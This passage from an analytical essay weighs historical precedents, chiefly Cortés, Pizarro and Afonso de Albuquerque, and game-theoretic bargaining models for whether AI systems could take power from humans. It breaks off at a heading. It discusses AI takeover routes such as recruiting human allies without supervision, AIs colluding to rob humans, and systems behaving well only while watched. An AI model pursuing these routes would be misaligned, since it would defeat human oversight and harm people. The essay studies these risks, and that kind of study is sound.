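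Portugal is a less encouraging example. The Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't get it back. According to Salib and Goldstein, foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This is the kind of damage Assadi predicts. But the Inquisition went on confiscating property for about two centuries, even though this harmed the country as a whole.

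The two proposals differ most in what they require of humans. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will still want human labour, and accept that AI rights would provide no lasting safety if that labour became worthless. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if people only collect rent and dividends.

Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $30 an hour folding laundry, while a person can earn only $20 an hour folding laundry. The AI is better at both jobs, but it still gains by designing drugs and paying the person to do its laundry. But software can be copied. If running another copy of the AI costs $5 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than a few dollars an hour to fold. People could still find some useful work because of comparative advantage, but the wages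 might not be enough to live on.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace (2023) thinks they have misunderstood why. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into cracks. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the food were sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People couldn't get this work by force, since all they can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs.

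Grace thinks people don't make deals with ants because they can't explain the deals to them. People could get a colony to leave the kitchen by offering it a plate of honey in the garden, if it could understand the offer. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't exist.

People do trade with a few wild animals that can understand a signal. In parts of Africa, honey hunters call to birds known as honeyguides, which lead them to bees' nests and eat the leftover wax. Communication makes this trade possible, but people have stopped calling in some places where they now keep bees or buy sugar and no longer need the birds' help.

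Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, because ants can at least do things we can't. She points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Such a deal might save people's lives, but they would still lose their land.

### How bargaining could fail

The bargaining model also helps explain why wars happen. Fearon identified two main reasons why rational leaders might miss a deal that would benefit both sides. They may have different information about who would win, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side can't be trusted to keep the deal later. Goldstein argues that both problems would be especially serious between humans and AIs.

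If the stronger side in the pot-of-100 example thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 80. If the weaker side thinks its own chance is 40% rather than 10%, it will insist on at least 30. Together they demand 110, so no split can satisfy both. Bargaining can't always prevent this, even when there is no commitment problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, write that when the two sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

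Disagreement of this kind is likely because nobody knows how to measure an AI's strength in a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Rival countries can often study earlier wars and count each other's tanks, but humans and AIs have never fought a war. Goldstein adds that biological weapons might not affect software, and that AIs might make decisions far faster than people can follow. Either side could also bluff. He expects many people to be overconfident because they will find it hard to think of an AI as anything but an obedient tool.

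Changes in relative power create a commitment problem even when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war. Suppose humans and AIs divide a pot of 100 now and another 100 in ten years, and the winner of a war today would take both. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance in ten years, and each side again loses 10 by fighting. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they wait, AIs can insist on at least 80 of the second pot, because they could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war then. Humans would therefore get at most 120, even if AIs gave them all of the first pot. Both sides would do better than war if AIs gave humans all of the first pot and 40 of the second, but AIs would have no reason to keep this promise once they were stronger.

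Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in this way. Goldstein's examples include Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a bomb. He expects AI to shift power unusually quickly because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may learn to improve themselves. Some concessions would also shift power. A deal that let AIs improve themselves freely would leave them stronger in the next negotiation, much as holding the Golan Heights gives Israel or Syria an advantage in any later war between them.

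This is a problem for Assadi's argument too. He thinks AIs will respect human property because they expect to become obsolete. But an AI that will soon be obsolete is also a declining power, and may want to take what it can before its successor arrives. Which motive is stronger depends on whether the AI expects others to protect its savings after it retires. People would have to convince the first generation of AIs that their savings would be protected, without being able to point to any AI that had already retired safely.

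Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns focal points, which are solutions people choose because they stand out and everyone expects others to choose them too. Armies have often stopped at rivers or borders, and have agreed to treat prisoners well because each side held some of the other's. AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians, so it is unclear what limits they and humans could both recognise and observe. Goldstein suggests giving AIs territory, among other measures, partly to make them more like a human opponent. Assadi is more hopeful because he thinks property is a focal point, which AIs would inherit if they used it as they developed.

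Researchers are also looking for ways to make AIs' promises more credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, which might show whether it intends to keep an agreement. With such tools, humans might be able to accept deals that are now too risky. But if AIs could make binding promises to each other, they could agree to rob humans and leave one another alone. Assadi's argument requires that AIs not coordinate this perfectly, and he doubts they ever will.

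## The view that analogies prove little

Kokotajlo reasons from Cortés, Russell from gorillas and Assadi from Alaska. They disagree about which precedent fits AI, but each thinks we can learn something from one. Matthew Barnett distrusts most analogies, though he has himself compared humanity to eighteenth-century aristocrats. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten comparisons that writers have used for AI. Russell compares building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, Carlsmith compares AI to an engineered virus, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compares it to nuclear weapons. Barnett thinks such comparisons tell us almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, yet leave people feeling that they have a model of that behavior.

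A model in this sense would explain how training gives a system its goals and what the system would then do in a particular situation. The virus comparison explains neither. Viruses copy themselves, so anyone who compares AI to a virus has assumed that an escaped AI would do the same, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett mainly complains that people choose analogies for the images they evoke. He cites a podcast on which Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and carefully raised, but as an adult it could still tear someone's face off. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid", and he suspects that a retriever would have undermined her point. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment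 is logically possible. People also take it as evidence that misalignment is more likely, and he rejects that inference.

Chris Leong, a reader, defended the chimpanzee analogy as a warning to people who assume an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it like a child. Barnett answered that appearances can deceive, but he saw no strong reason to think they did in this case.

I's possible to get a little further by asking why retrievers are safe.

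Upbringing explains only part of the difference, because people have also bred dogs for their temperament over thousands of years, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Training an AI is more like breeding than upbringing, since developers repeatedly adjust the system itself and keep the versions that behave well. This makes the retriever the better analogy. But a capable AI might behave well in order to be chosen, which puppies don't do. We need to know whether selecting for good behaviour produces a system that also behaves well when nobody is checking, and we can't learn that from either animal.

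Barnett makes the same complaint about a more technical comparison, between AI training and evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, and Soares argues that training an AI towards a goal may likewise fail to give it that goal. Barnett asks why we shouldn't instead compare training to the way one person learns over a lifetime. He also cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that modern people grew up in the modern world, rather than learning in the ancient one and then moving here. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two systems that behave differently after different training, whereas the worry about AI is that one system will change its behaviour after its training has finished.

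Barnett then pictures a future in which AI systems are "born directly into our society", speak our languages, fill jobs shaped for humans and improve gradually under growing regulation. He says this picture is meant to be evocative, not an argument, but he also calls it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. David Manheim, who also works on AI risk, replied the next day that the extrapolation relies on comparisons too, but leaves them unstated. Even the word "straightforward" suggests that a straight line is more natural than a curve or a jump. Manheim wrote that without an explicit model, this is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that with an open analogy, people at least know what they are arguing about.

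Manheim seems right about this. An extrapolation uses today's AI as the source case and future AI as the target case. Today's AI resembles future AI much more closely than a chimpanzee or a conquistador does, which counts in Barnett's favour. But if current systems are fairly safe because people can still correct them and switch them off, the comparison is less reassuring, since people may not be able to do that with more capable systems.

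People who fear AI can be just as selective. *But AI is Different*, an essay on the superintelligence debate, describes how they dismiss reassuring precedents. When someone argues that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. The point about power is a good one, because slaves' limited power helped slaveholders keep control. A general appeal to strangeness is weaker, because if AI is too strange to compare with slavery, it may also be too strange to compare with the conquest of Mexico.

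### What makes a good analogy

The philosopher Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), writes that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies. Counting similarities doesn't work. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but his argument left out whether the planets had liquid water or breathable air. Galileo concluded from a single similarity that the moon has mountains. He saw points of light just beyond the edge of the sunlit part, and knew that mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the ground around them does. His argument was better than Reid's because he knew what produced the same effect on Earth.

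In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions for a good analogy, two of which matter most here. The first is that the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source case. The second is that nothing central to how the source case worked is known to be missing from the target. For example, physicists once learned a great deal about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

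Bartha considers both conditions slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but it was a good guess, and he proposed an experiment to test it. Bartha also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. His own version requires that the shared features be clearly connected to the outcome in the source case, though the connection need not be causal. It also requires that no critical difference would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

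The argument "Cortés overthrew an empire with a few hundred men, so an AI with few resources could overthrow human governments" fails the first of these tests. The claimed similarity is a small starting force, which was a handicap for Cortés and not a cause of his victory. A better argument would use something that helped him and that an AI would also have. If he won mainly by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies, an AI that can talk to people and pay them might do something similar. If he won mainly because of smallpox, his victory gives no reason to fear AI unless someone can show that an AI would have a comparable advantage.

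The second test also depends on why Cortés won. An AI's lack of a body is a serious difference if Spanish swordsmanship decided the war, but a much smaller one if local allies did most of the fighting. The version about allies has a different problem, which is that developers can read an AI's messages and shut it down, and the Aztecs could do neither to Cortés. This difference would block the analogy if developers could be relied on to notice a plot in time. Nobody knows whether they would, so the difference only weakens the analogy.

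A better sentence would be "Cortés won largely by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies, and an AI that could talk to people unsupervised might recruit allies too, so it might be able to overthrow governments despite having few resources." This is less striking than the original but much easier to check. A historian could dispute the claim about Cortés, and a developer could limit an AI's unsupervised contact with people.

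Even an analogy that passes both tests may show only that a conclusion is plausible. Bartha distinguishes an idea that deserves investigation from one that has a particular probability of being true, and warns that it is hard to translate between the two. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough to use stronger arguments. The study of AI takeover is clearly such a field. The improved sentence about Cortés is a reason to study whether AI systems could recruit people, but it provides no estimate of how likely they are to succeed.

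### Choosing cases by how they ended

Arguments from many precedents also face a selection problem. Miller's 2026 essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases in which something similar went wrong. It concludes that "again and again" the losers had let a more capable force inside their defences. But Miller chose cases that ended badly. A search for such cases would miss the popes, who have employed Swiss soldiers as bodyguards since 1506 without losing the papacy to them.

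This is selection bias, the error of choosing cases because they had the outcome in question. To see how much it matters, suppose that 300 expeditions set out against larger societies, each with the same independent chance of a spectacular success. If the chance is 1%, there is a 5% probability of no successes, 15% of exactly one, 22% of exactly two and about 58% of three or more. If the chance is 10%, we should expect about 30 successes, and at least three are almost certain.

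Suppose a writer goes looking for successes and finds three. The chance of this was 58% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one, so the finding favours the higher rate by only about 1.7 to one. A reader who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 63%. Three successes would be very different evidence if the writer had found them in another way.

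| How the three successes came to light | Probability if 1% succeed | Probability if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A search for successes finds at least three | 58% | almost 100% |
| Three expeditions picked at random all succeed | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| A check of all 300 finds exactly three | 23% | less than 1 in a billion |

If three cases picked at random were all successes, they would favour the higher rate by 1,000 to one, but a full count that found only three successes would practically rule it out. Adding success stories strengthens the case less than it seems to, because the length of the list depends partly on how hard someone searched. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which can quickly produce historical parallels for almost anything.

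### Kokotajlo's defence

Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking. He accepted that history is full of great conquerors, such as Alexander and Genghis Khan, who may have been exceptionally talented or lucky. But he thought it could hardly be a coincidence that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso came from the same small region in the same period, and that dozens of less successful conquerors followed them.

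He is probably right that the three shared an advantage. But this doesn't tell us how often such expeditions succeeded, and it makes the three cases less useful as separate evidence. Pizarro, for example, had learned from Cortés, so his victory was partly a repeat of Cortés's.

Kokotajlo's second defence is that he found Afonso by predicting that a third such conqueror must exist. This is better than picking a case he already knew would fit, because the search could have found nothing. If each of the 300 expeditions had a 1% chance of success, and we already know of two successes, the probability of at least one more is 72%. If the chance was 10%, the probability is almost 100%. A correct prediction therefore favours the higher rate by only about 1.4 to one.

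He also denied that the conquistadors failed often and succeeded only a few times. He pointed out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to conquer. However, this counts targets rather than attempts. Several expeditions can attack the same target, and a campaign that succeeds overall can include defeats, as Afonso's did at Aden.

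None of this does much damage to Kokotajlo's conclusion that small forces occasionally conquer large regions, because one genuine example is enough to support it, however he found it. Selection bias is a much bigger problem for Miller's claim that more capable newcomers typically take control. In the comments on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. Such cases would help show which defences work, as well as how often newcomers win.

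### Counting within a reference class

Barnett accepts one use of analogies as evidence. A historical case can belong to a reference class, a set of past events treated as the same kind of event as the one being forecast. He thinks anyone who argues this way should look for every relevant case, including counterexamples, and work out how often the outcome occurred.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before, largely because superhuman AI has no real precedent. The difficulty is choosing the class, because two people who count cases correctly can still disagree if they choose different classes. Someone who treats AI as a new technology can point to thousands of inventions, none of which has displaced humanity, and will conclude that the risk is tiny. The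 risk will probably seem much higher to someone who compares AI to a more capable species arriving in another's territory, though that class has far fewer cases.

Manheim made a similar point to Barnett, writing that reference classes are always open to debate. Leong suggested that writers compare their analogy with a plausible rival and explain why theirs is better, which would also help with reference classes. For the two classes above, writers would have to explain why inventions have so far stayed under human control, why some species displaced others, and which of those causes is likely to apply to AI.

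## Whether greater capability decided the European conquests

Historians disagree about why Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso won, and what their victories suggest about AI depends on the reason. Comparing the three cases is useful because their circumstances differed. Epidemics struck Mexico and Peru but did not help the Portuguese in Asia. Steel weapons were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Afonso's opponents had plenty of them. The Portuguese used ships to win battles in the Indian Ocean, but ships were of no use to Pizarro in the Andes.

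*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by Matthew Restall, a historian of colonial Latin America, is a well-known attack on the idea that Europeans won simply because they had better weapons. In a passage that the blog Far Outliers posted as *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among native peoples, and Spanish steel. He argues that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

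If he is right, we can't divide the credit into shares, as one of Kokotajlo's readers did by attributing the fall of the Incas 80% to disease. Suppose an expedition has a 50% chance of success with all three factors and a 5% chance if any one is missing. Removing any one factor, such as disease, lowers the chance by 45 percentage points. The three reductions add up to 135 points, but the chance was only 50% to begin with.

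The military historian Bret Devereaux takes almost the opposite view. He thinks that germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations alone would probably have given almost any Old World farming society an overwhelming advantage. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Restall is explaining why particular expeditions succeeded, while Devereaux is explaining why the Old World was likely to conquer the New eventually. Restall's question is more relevant here because Kokotajlo's argument is about small forces that win quickly.

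### Epidemics

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with the soldiers who came to arrest Cortés. By the time it broke out in Tenochtitlan that autumn, Cortés had already allied with the Tlaxcalans, taken Moctezuma hostage and fled the city. The disease can't explain how he got so far in his first year, but it helps explain why the Aztecs didn't defeat him in the next. It killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the people of central Mexico, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had driven the Spaniards out and died after about 80 days on the throne.

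The smallpox epidemic killed Cortés's allies too. If coalitions of 100,000 and 80,000 each lose 40%, the ratio between them stays the same. But many of the Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, so few of them died, and they became a larger part of their coalition. Some towns whose rulers had died asked Cortés to choose the successors. Disease may therefore better explain why the Spaniards came to rule their allies than why Tenochtitlan fell.

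An epidemic reached Peru before Pizarro did. In the 1520s it probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huascar, then went to war over the throne. Some historians doubt that the disease was smallpox. It seems to have helped Pizarro mainly by starting the civil war rather than by depleting the Inca army, since Atahualpa still had tens of thousands of soldiers near Cajamarca in 1532.

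Epidemics do not explain Afonso's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Kokotajlo takes this as evidence that disease was not essential. But as Matthew Barnett pointed out to him in 2020, Afonso captured trading ports, not whole civilisations. We would expect that difference if disease helped turn footholds into empires.

Barnett considered disease the main cause of both American conquests. Kokotajlo replied that if the Spaniards faced odds of 10,000 to one and disease killed 90% of their opponents, they still faced odds of 1,000 to one, so something else must explain their success. Barnett thought this underestimated what an epidemic does to a society. If nine in ten people die, the society may also be left without commanders or a harvest, and it loses far more than 90% of its strength.

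The first epidemics were probably less deadly than that, and much of the population loss came later in the century. Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, yet no small band of outsiders took over France or England. The Byzantine Empire, which had just been through a civil war, did lose Gallipoli to the Ottomans in 1354. This fits Restall's view fairly well, since the plague helped outsiders most where people were already fighting each other.

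### Allies and civil war

According to Restall, native allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. In Mexico the allies also supplied thousands of porters, who carried the timbers for Cortés's 13 boats over the mountains to the lake. Cortés could negotiate with local rulers largely thanks to Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

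Mexico was divided when Cortés landed, though not in a civil war. The Aztec empire was a collection of city-states that paid tribute to three leading cities. In Texcoco, one of the three, royal brothers had been quarrelling over the throne since about 1515, and one faction joined Cortés. None of these people thought of themselves as "Indians" with a common interest in keeping Europeans out.

Peru's civil war was more recent and bloodier. Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huascar and occupied Cusco, so many people there welcomed the Spaniards as a way to get rid of the occupiers. But most of this support came after Pizarro had captured Atahualpa, so it can't explain how 168 men seized the emperor with an army nearby.

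The Portuguese also benefited from local rivalries. The ruler of Cochin, on India's south-west coast, let them build a fort because he wanted help against his stronger neighbour, Calicut. Timoji, a local sea captain, helped persuade Afonso to attack Goa.

Division can't be a complete explanation, because almost every large society is divided, and the conquistadors were too. It also doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge of a coalition in which they made up about one soldier in a hundred. Part of the answer may be that they were outsiders. Tlaxcala's neighbours had good reason to fear Tlaxcala, but at first less reason to fear a few hundred foreigners, so Cortés could make deals with peoples who distrusted each other. Unlike his local allies, he could also get more men, horses and gunpowder by sea.

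Restall also argues that there was less conquest to explain than the Spaniards claimed. SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives the example of Francisco de Montejo, who exaggerated how much of Yucatán Spain already controlled when he sought royal approval for an expedition there. Cortés had done much the same in a letter ten years earlier. Once conquistadors declared a region conquered, they could call anyone there who resisted a rebel. Whatever allowed Cortés to overthrow an imperial capital in two years did not give Spain control of the whole country. Jones (1998), in *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*, dates the capture of the last independent native capital to 13 March 1697, nearly 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell.

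### Steel and horses

Guns mattered less than people often suppose. Restall writes that the harquebus, an early long gun, needed a support for its barrel and powder that was hard to keep dry in the tropics. A Spaniard who had one was lucky to fire a single shot before using it as a club. Cannon were scarce and hard to move without roads.

Restall thinks the steel sword was worth more than a horse, a gun and a war dog together. The Aztecs' obsidian blades were very sharp but brittle, and Andean clubs and axes were shorter than the swords. A Spaniard with a sword could fight for hours and suffer only bruises and light wounds. In his account, steel kept small groups of Spaniards alive until their allies could save them. The Spaniards also fought to kill, while the Aztecs often tried to take prisoners for sacrifice, according to SuperSummary.

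Others give more credit to horses. The art historian Samuel Edgerton objects in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, that Restall greatly underestimates the mounted lancer, whom he compares to a tank. The Spaniards had few horses, but their opponents had none and had no effective defence against them. Cartwright, in *Weapons of the Conquistadors*, considers armoured cavalry the most devastating Spanish weapon.

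The advantage the Spaniards got from their weapons and horses depended largely on the terrain. On open ground, a few dozen riders could scatter thousands of men. But when the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan along a narrow causeway in June 1520, their horses and armour did not prevent a disaster. The siege of Cusco in 1536 is better evidence of this advantage than the ambush at Cajamarca, because by then the Incas had known about steel and horses for years. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, helped by Andean allies, held the city against tens of thousands of attackers. But the Incas destroyed several relief columns in the mountains, where they could roll boulders onto the riders.

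Steel and horses explain very little about European conquests in Asia. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, note that the Portuguese in India repeatedly said that their opponents had firearms and steel swords. They add that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire the way Pizarro's men brought down the Incas.

Devereaux writes that even an ancient Roman or Chinese army, from about 1,500 years before Cortés, would have shared many of the Spaniards' advantages over the Aztecs if it could have reached Mexico. The Spaniards did not have godlike weapons, but their military technology may have been thousands of years ahead of the Aztecs'. If so, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that a modest advantage is enough. Kokotajlo reasonably doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment could have conquered Mexico, but this shows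 at most that equipment wasn't sufficient, not that the gap in equipment was small.

### Experience and surprise

Restall agrees with Kokotajlo that the conquistadors relied on experience, but he describes their methods as routine more than cunning. By 1519 Spaniards in the Caribbean had spent a generation capturing local rulers, finding interpreters and turning one people against another. SuperSummary quotes Restall's view that Cortés and Pizarro "were not original in their decisions and actions". The Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for most of a century before Afonso sailed. Such experience helps explain how several men from the same region could succeed without all being geniuses.

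But experience of conquest did not always bring success. Montejo had sailed to Mexico with Cortés, yet his early attempts to conquer Yucatán failed. One likely reason is that the Maya there had no emperor whose capture would have paralysed the rest of them.

Surprise probably explains more about Cajamarca than any other cause. Atahualpa had reports about the strangers and their horses, but he doesn't seem to have expected so few men to attack him in the middle of his empire. In Mexico, surprise helps explain how the Spaniards took Moctezuma hostage, but not how they won the final siege. By then the Aztecs had been fighting them for a year. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap Cortés's boats and fixed captured swords to long poles for use against horses.

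The Portuguese lost the advantage of surprise within a decade. When they bombarded Calicut in 1500, the city had almost nothing to fire back with. In March 1508, an Egyptian and Indian fleet defeated them off Chaul in western India. According to one contemporary account, a heavy gun sank the Portuguese flagship.

### Ships and the limits of sea power

Cortés's boats gave him control of the lake around Tenochtitlan, so he could cut off the city's food and protect his troops on the causeways. Kokotajlo came to think the boats might have been necessary for victory. In Peru, ships brought men and supplies but were not used in the fighting inland.

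Ships are the best single explanation for Portugal's success in the Indian Ocean. In 1502, according to Subrahmanyam and Parker, a Portuguese squadron of 18 vessels met about 90 Indian ships off the Malabar coast. The Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing heavy guns at the hulls, then turned and fired again. They sank several ships and suffered hardly any damage. Ships also let Afonso concentrate a thousand men against one port at a time, while nobody in the region could attack Portugal.

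Even at sea, the Portuguese advantage was not constant. The Portuguese ran short of gunpowder at Chaul. They won the next major battle, at Diu in 1509, after the Egyptian fleet's local allies abandoned it. Afonso's ships bombarded Malacca but could not force it to surrender, so his men had to storm the city. By 1513 Afonso was telling his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany did.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman uses this kind of evidence in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) to argue that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary, he attributes European expansion to disease in the Americas, deference to strong Asian and African states, and control of the sea "by default". The large land empires cared little about war and trade at sea, so the Europeans had less competition there. China had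 sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century and then stopped. Portugal's success therefore depended partly on stronger states choosing not to compete at sea.

Hare, in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, quotes Sharman's description of expansion as "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". Kinkel (2019), also reviewing the book, writes that European trading rights in Asia depended largely on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. In 1632 the Mughals besieged and captured the Portuguese settlement at Hughli, in Bengal. No European army fought a war of conquest against the Mughals until the eighteenth century.

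China dealt with the Portuguese sooner. In 1521 Ming officials ordered them to leave Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, and they refused. Balfour (1970) describes a siege that lasted from July to September, after which three Portuguese ships slipped away in a thunderstorm. The Portuguese had a clear advantage in guns in 1521. When they came back with a new fleet in August 1522, some 80 Ming ships met them with cannon fire. The Portuguese advantage was by then very small, if it still existed, according to The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen*, which draws on the historian Tonio Andrade. The Portuguese got a permanent base at Macau in the 1550s with the permission of Chinese officials, and paid China rent for it until the 1840s.

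### The case for a military revolution

Sharman mainly disputes the military revolution thesis, which the historian Geoffrey Parker applied to Europe's overseas empires in a 1988 book. According to the thesis, constant war among European states produced heavy artillery, fortresses that could withstand it, sailing warships with large guns, and infantry that fired in volleys. In this account, these innovations then helped relatively small numbers of Europeans conquer territory abroad.

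Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, defends the military revolution thesis against Sharman and other critics. Western European states claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500. By 1775, before industrialisation could have made much difference, they claimed just over a third and dominated the oceans. Parker thinks the military innovations mattered most in combination. Warships could deliver troops to a distant coast, and a fortress let a few hundred of them stay there. The fortress that Afonso de Albuquerque built at Malacca helped hold the city for 130 years, until another European power took it.

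The economist Philip Hoffman also attributes Europe's success to gunpowder technology. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that European rulers, competing with each other, developed gunpowder weapons and put them on warships, which often let them dictate terms to Asian powers.

Sharman replies in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. They were usually small, often private, and rarely used massed volley fire. According to a review of *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, Portugal and the Habsburgs did commit huge numbers of men and large sums of money to North Africa, but gained little. North Africa is a useful test but an imperfect one, because the Ottomans, who fought the Habsburgs there, also had a strong gunpowder army.

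Parker's figure for land is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes Siberia and large parts of the Americas, where few people lived and European control was often mostly nominal. Most of the world's people lived in Asia, under Asian rulers. But Sharman's "by default" seems to understate how much the warships mattered. Calicut was a trading port with good reason to care about the sea, and its allies still lost the battle of 1502. By the 1750s, the East India Company was also winning battles on land in Bengal, before British industry could have given it much of an advantage.

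The two sides disagree least about Mexico and Peru, the cases that matter most for Kokotajlo. Subrahmanyam and Parker accept that the Spaniards had "no particular need" of the military revolution there, because they fought few sieges and even fewer naval battles. Subrahmanyam and Parker think even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies. A slight advantage often lasted only a few years where opponents could buy guns, hire foreign experts and copy what they saw, as in India and China.

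### How Kokotajlo tested his explanation

When Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors in February 2020, he had relied mostly on Wikipedia. After Barnett and others objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and then turned to William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, which date from the 1840s. The main predictions he wrote down before reading them were these:

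| Prediction | Probability | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies were within a factor of ten of those among his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| The book would show that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Cortés knew much more than the Aztecs about earlier encounters with Europeans | 90% | Probably |
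| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were less cunning in diplomacy | 65% | Unclear |
| In Mexico, armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses mattered most |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing Inca numbers and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro learned from Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
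| The Incas knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

Leaving out the unclear one, we would expect about six of these nine predictions to come true if the probabilities were accurate, and seven did. This is a good result, and writing the predictions down made it harder for Kokotajlo to convince himself afterwards that he had been right all along. But the scoring rules were vague, as a reader pointed out at the time. For instance, Kokotajlo had given examples of what a disadvantage in cunning might look like, but hadn't said how many such mistakes the Aztecs would have to make or how serious they had to be. Several predictions were also about what he would conclude, so their success may reflect his judgement as much as what happened in Mexico.

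The prediction about Cortés's chances without disease is the most important and one of the hardest to check. Kokotajlo put his chance of success at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, mainly because Cortés had ruled Mexico through Moctezuma for several months before smallpox arrived. But the evidence for this comes largely from Cortés and his companions, who wanted the king to believe that they had already won an empire. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that Cortés largely invented this period of control. If so, Cortés was much further from victory when the epidemic began than Kokotajlo assumed.

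The age of Prescott's books matters for the same reason. Prescott relied heavily on Spanish accounts, and historians only began to give disease a central role in the 1960s. A reader recommended more recent books, including Restall's *Seven Myths*. Kokotajlo replied that they might be more slanted than Prescott's, because they argued for a thesis while Prescott was mainly trying to recount events. But a book that mainly recounts events can still repeat the bias in its sources.

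Three history books persuaded Kokotajlo to withdraw his caveat about chaos: Prescott's, Charles Mann's *1493*, which is mostly about the worldwide effects of contact between the hemispheres, and one about the Portuguese. He was probably right that disease was not the whole explanation, but withdrawing the caveat seems to go too far, because Cortés and Pizarro both completed their conquests amid epidemics and wars between local peoples. Afonso's capture of ports shows that a small force can sometimes succeed without an epidemic, but not that it can then conquer an empire.

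### What each cause would mean for AI

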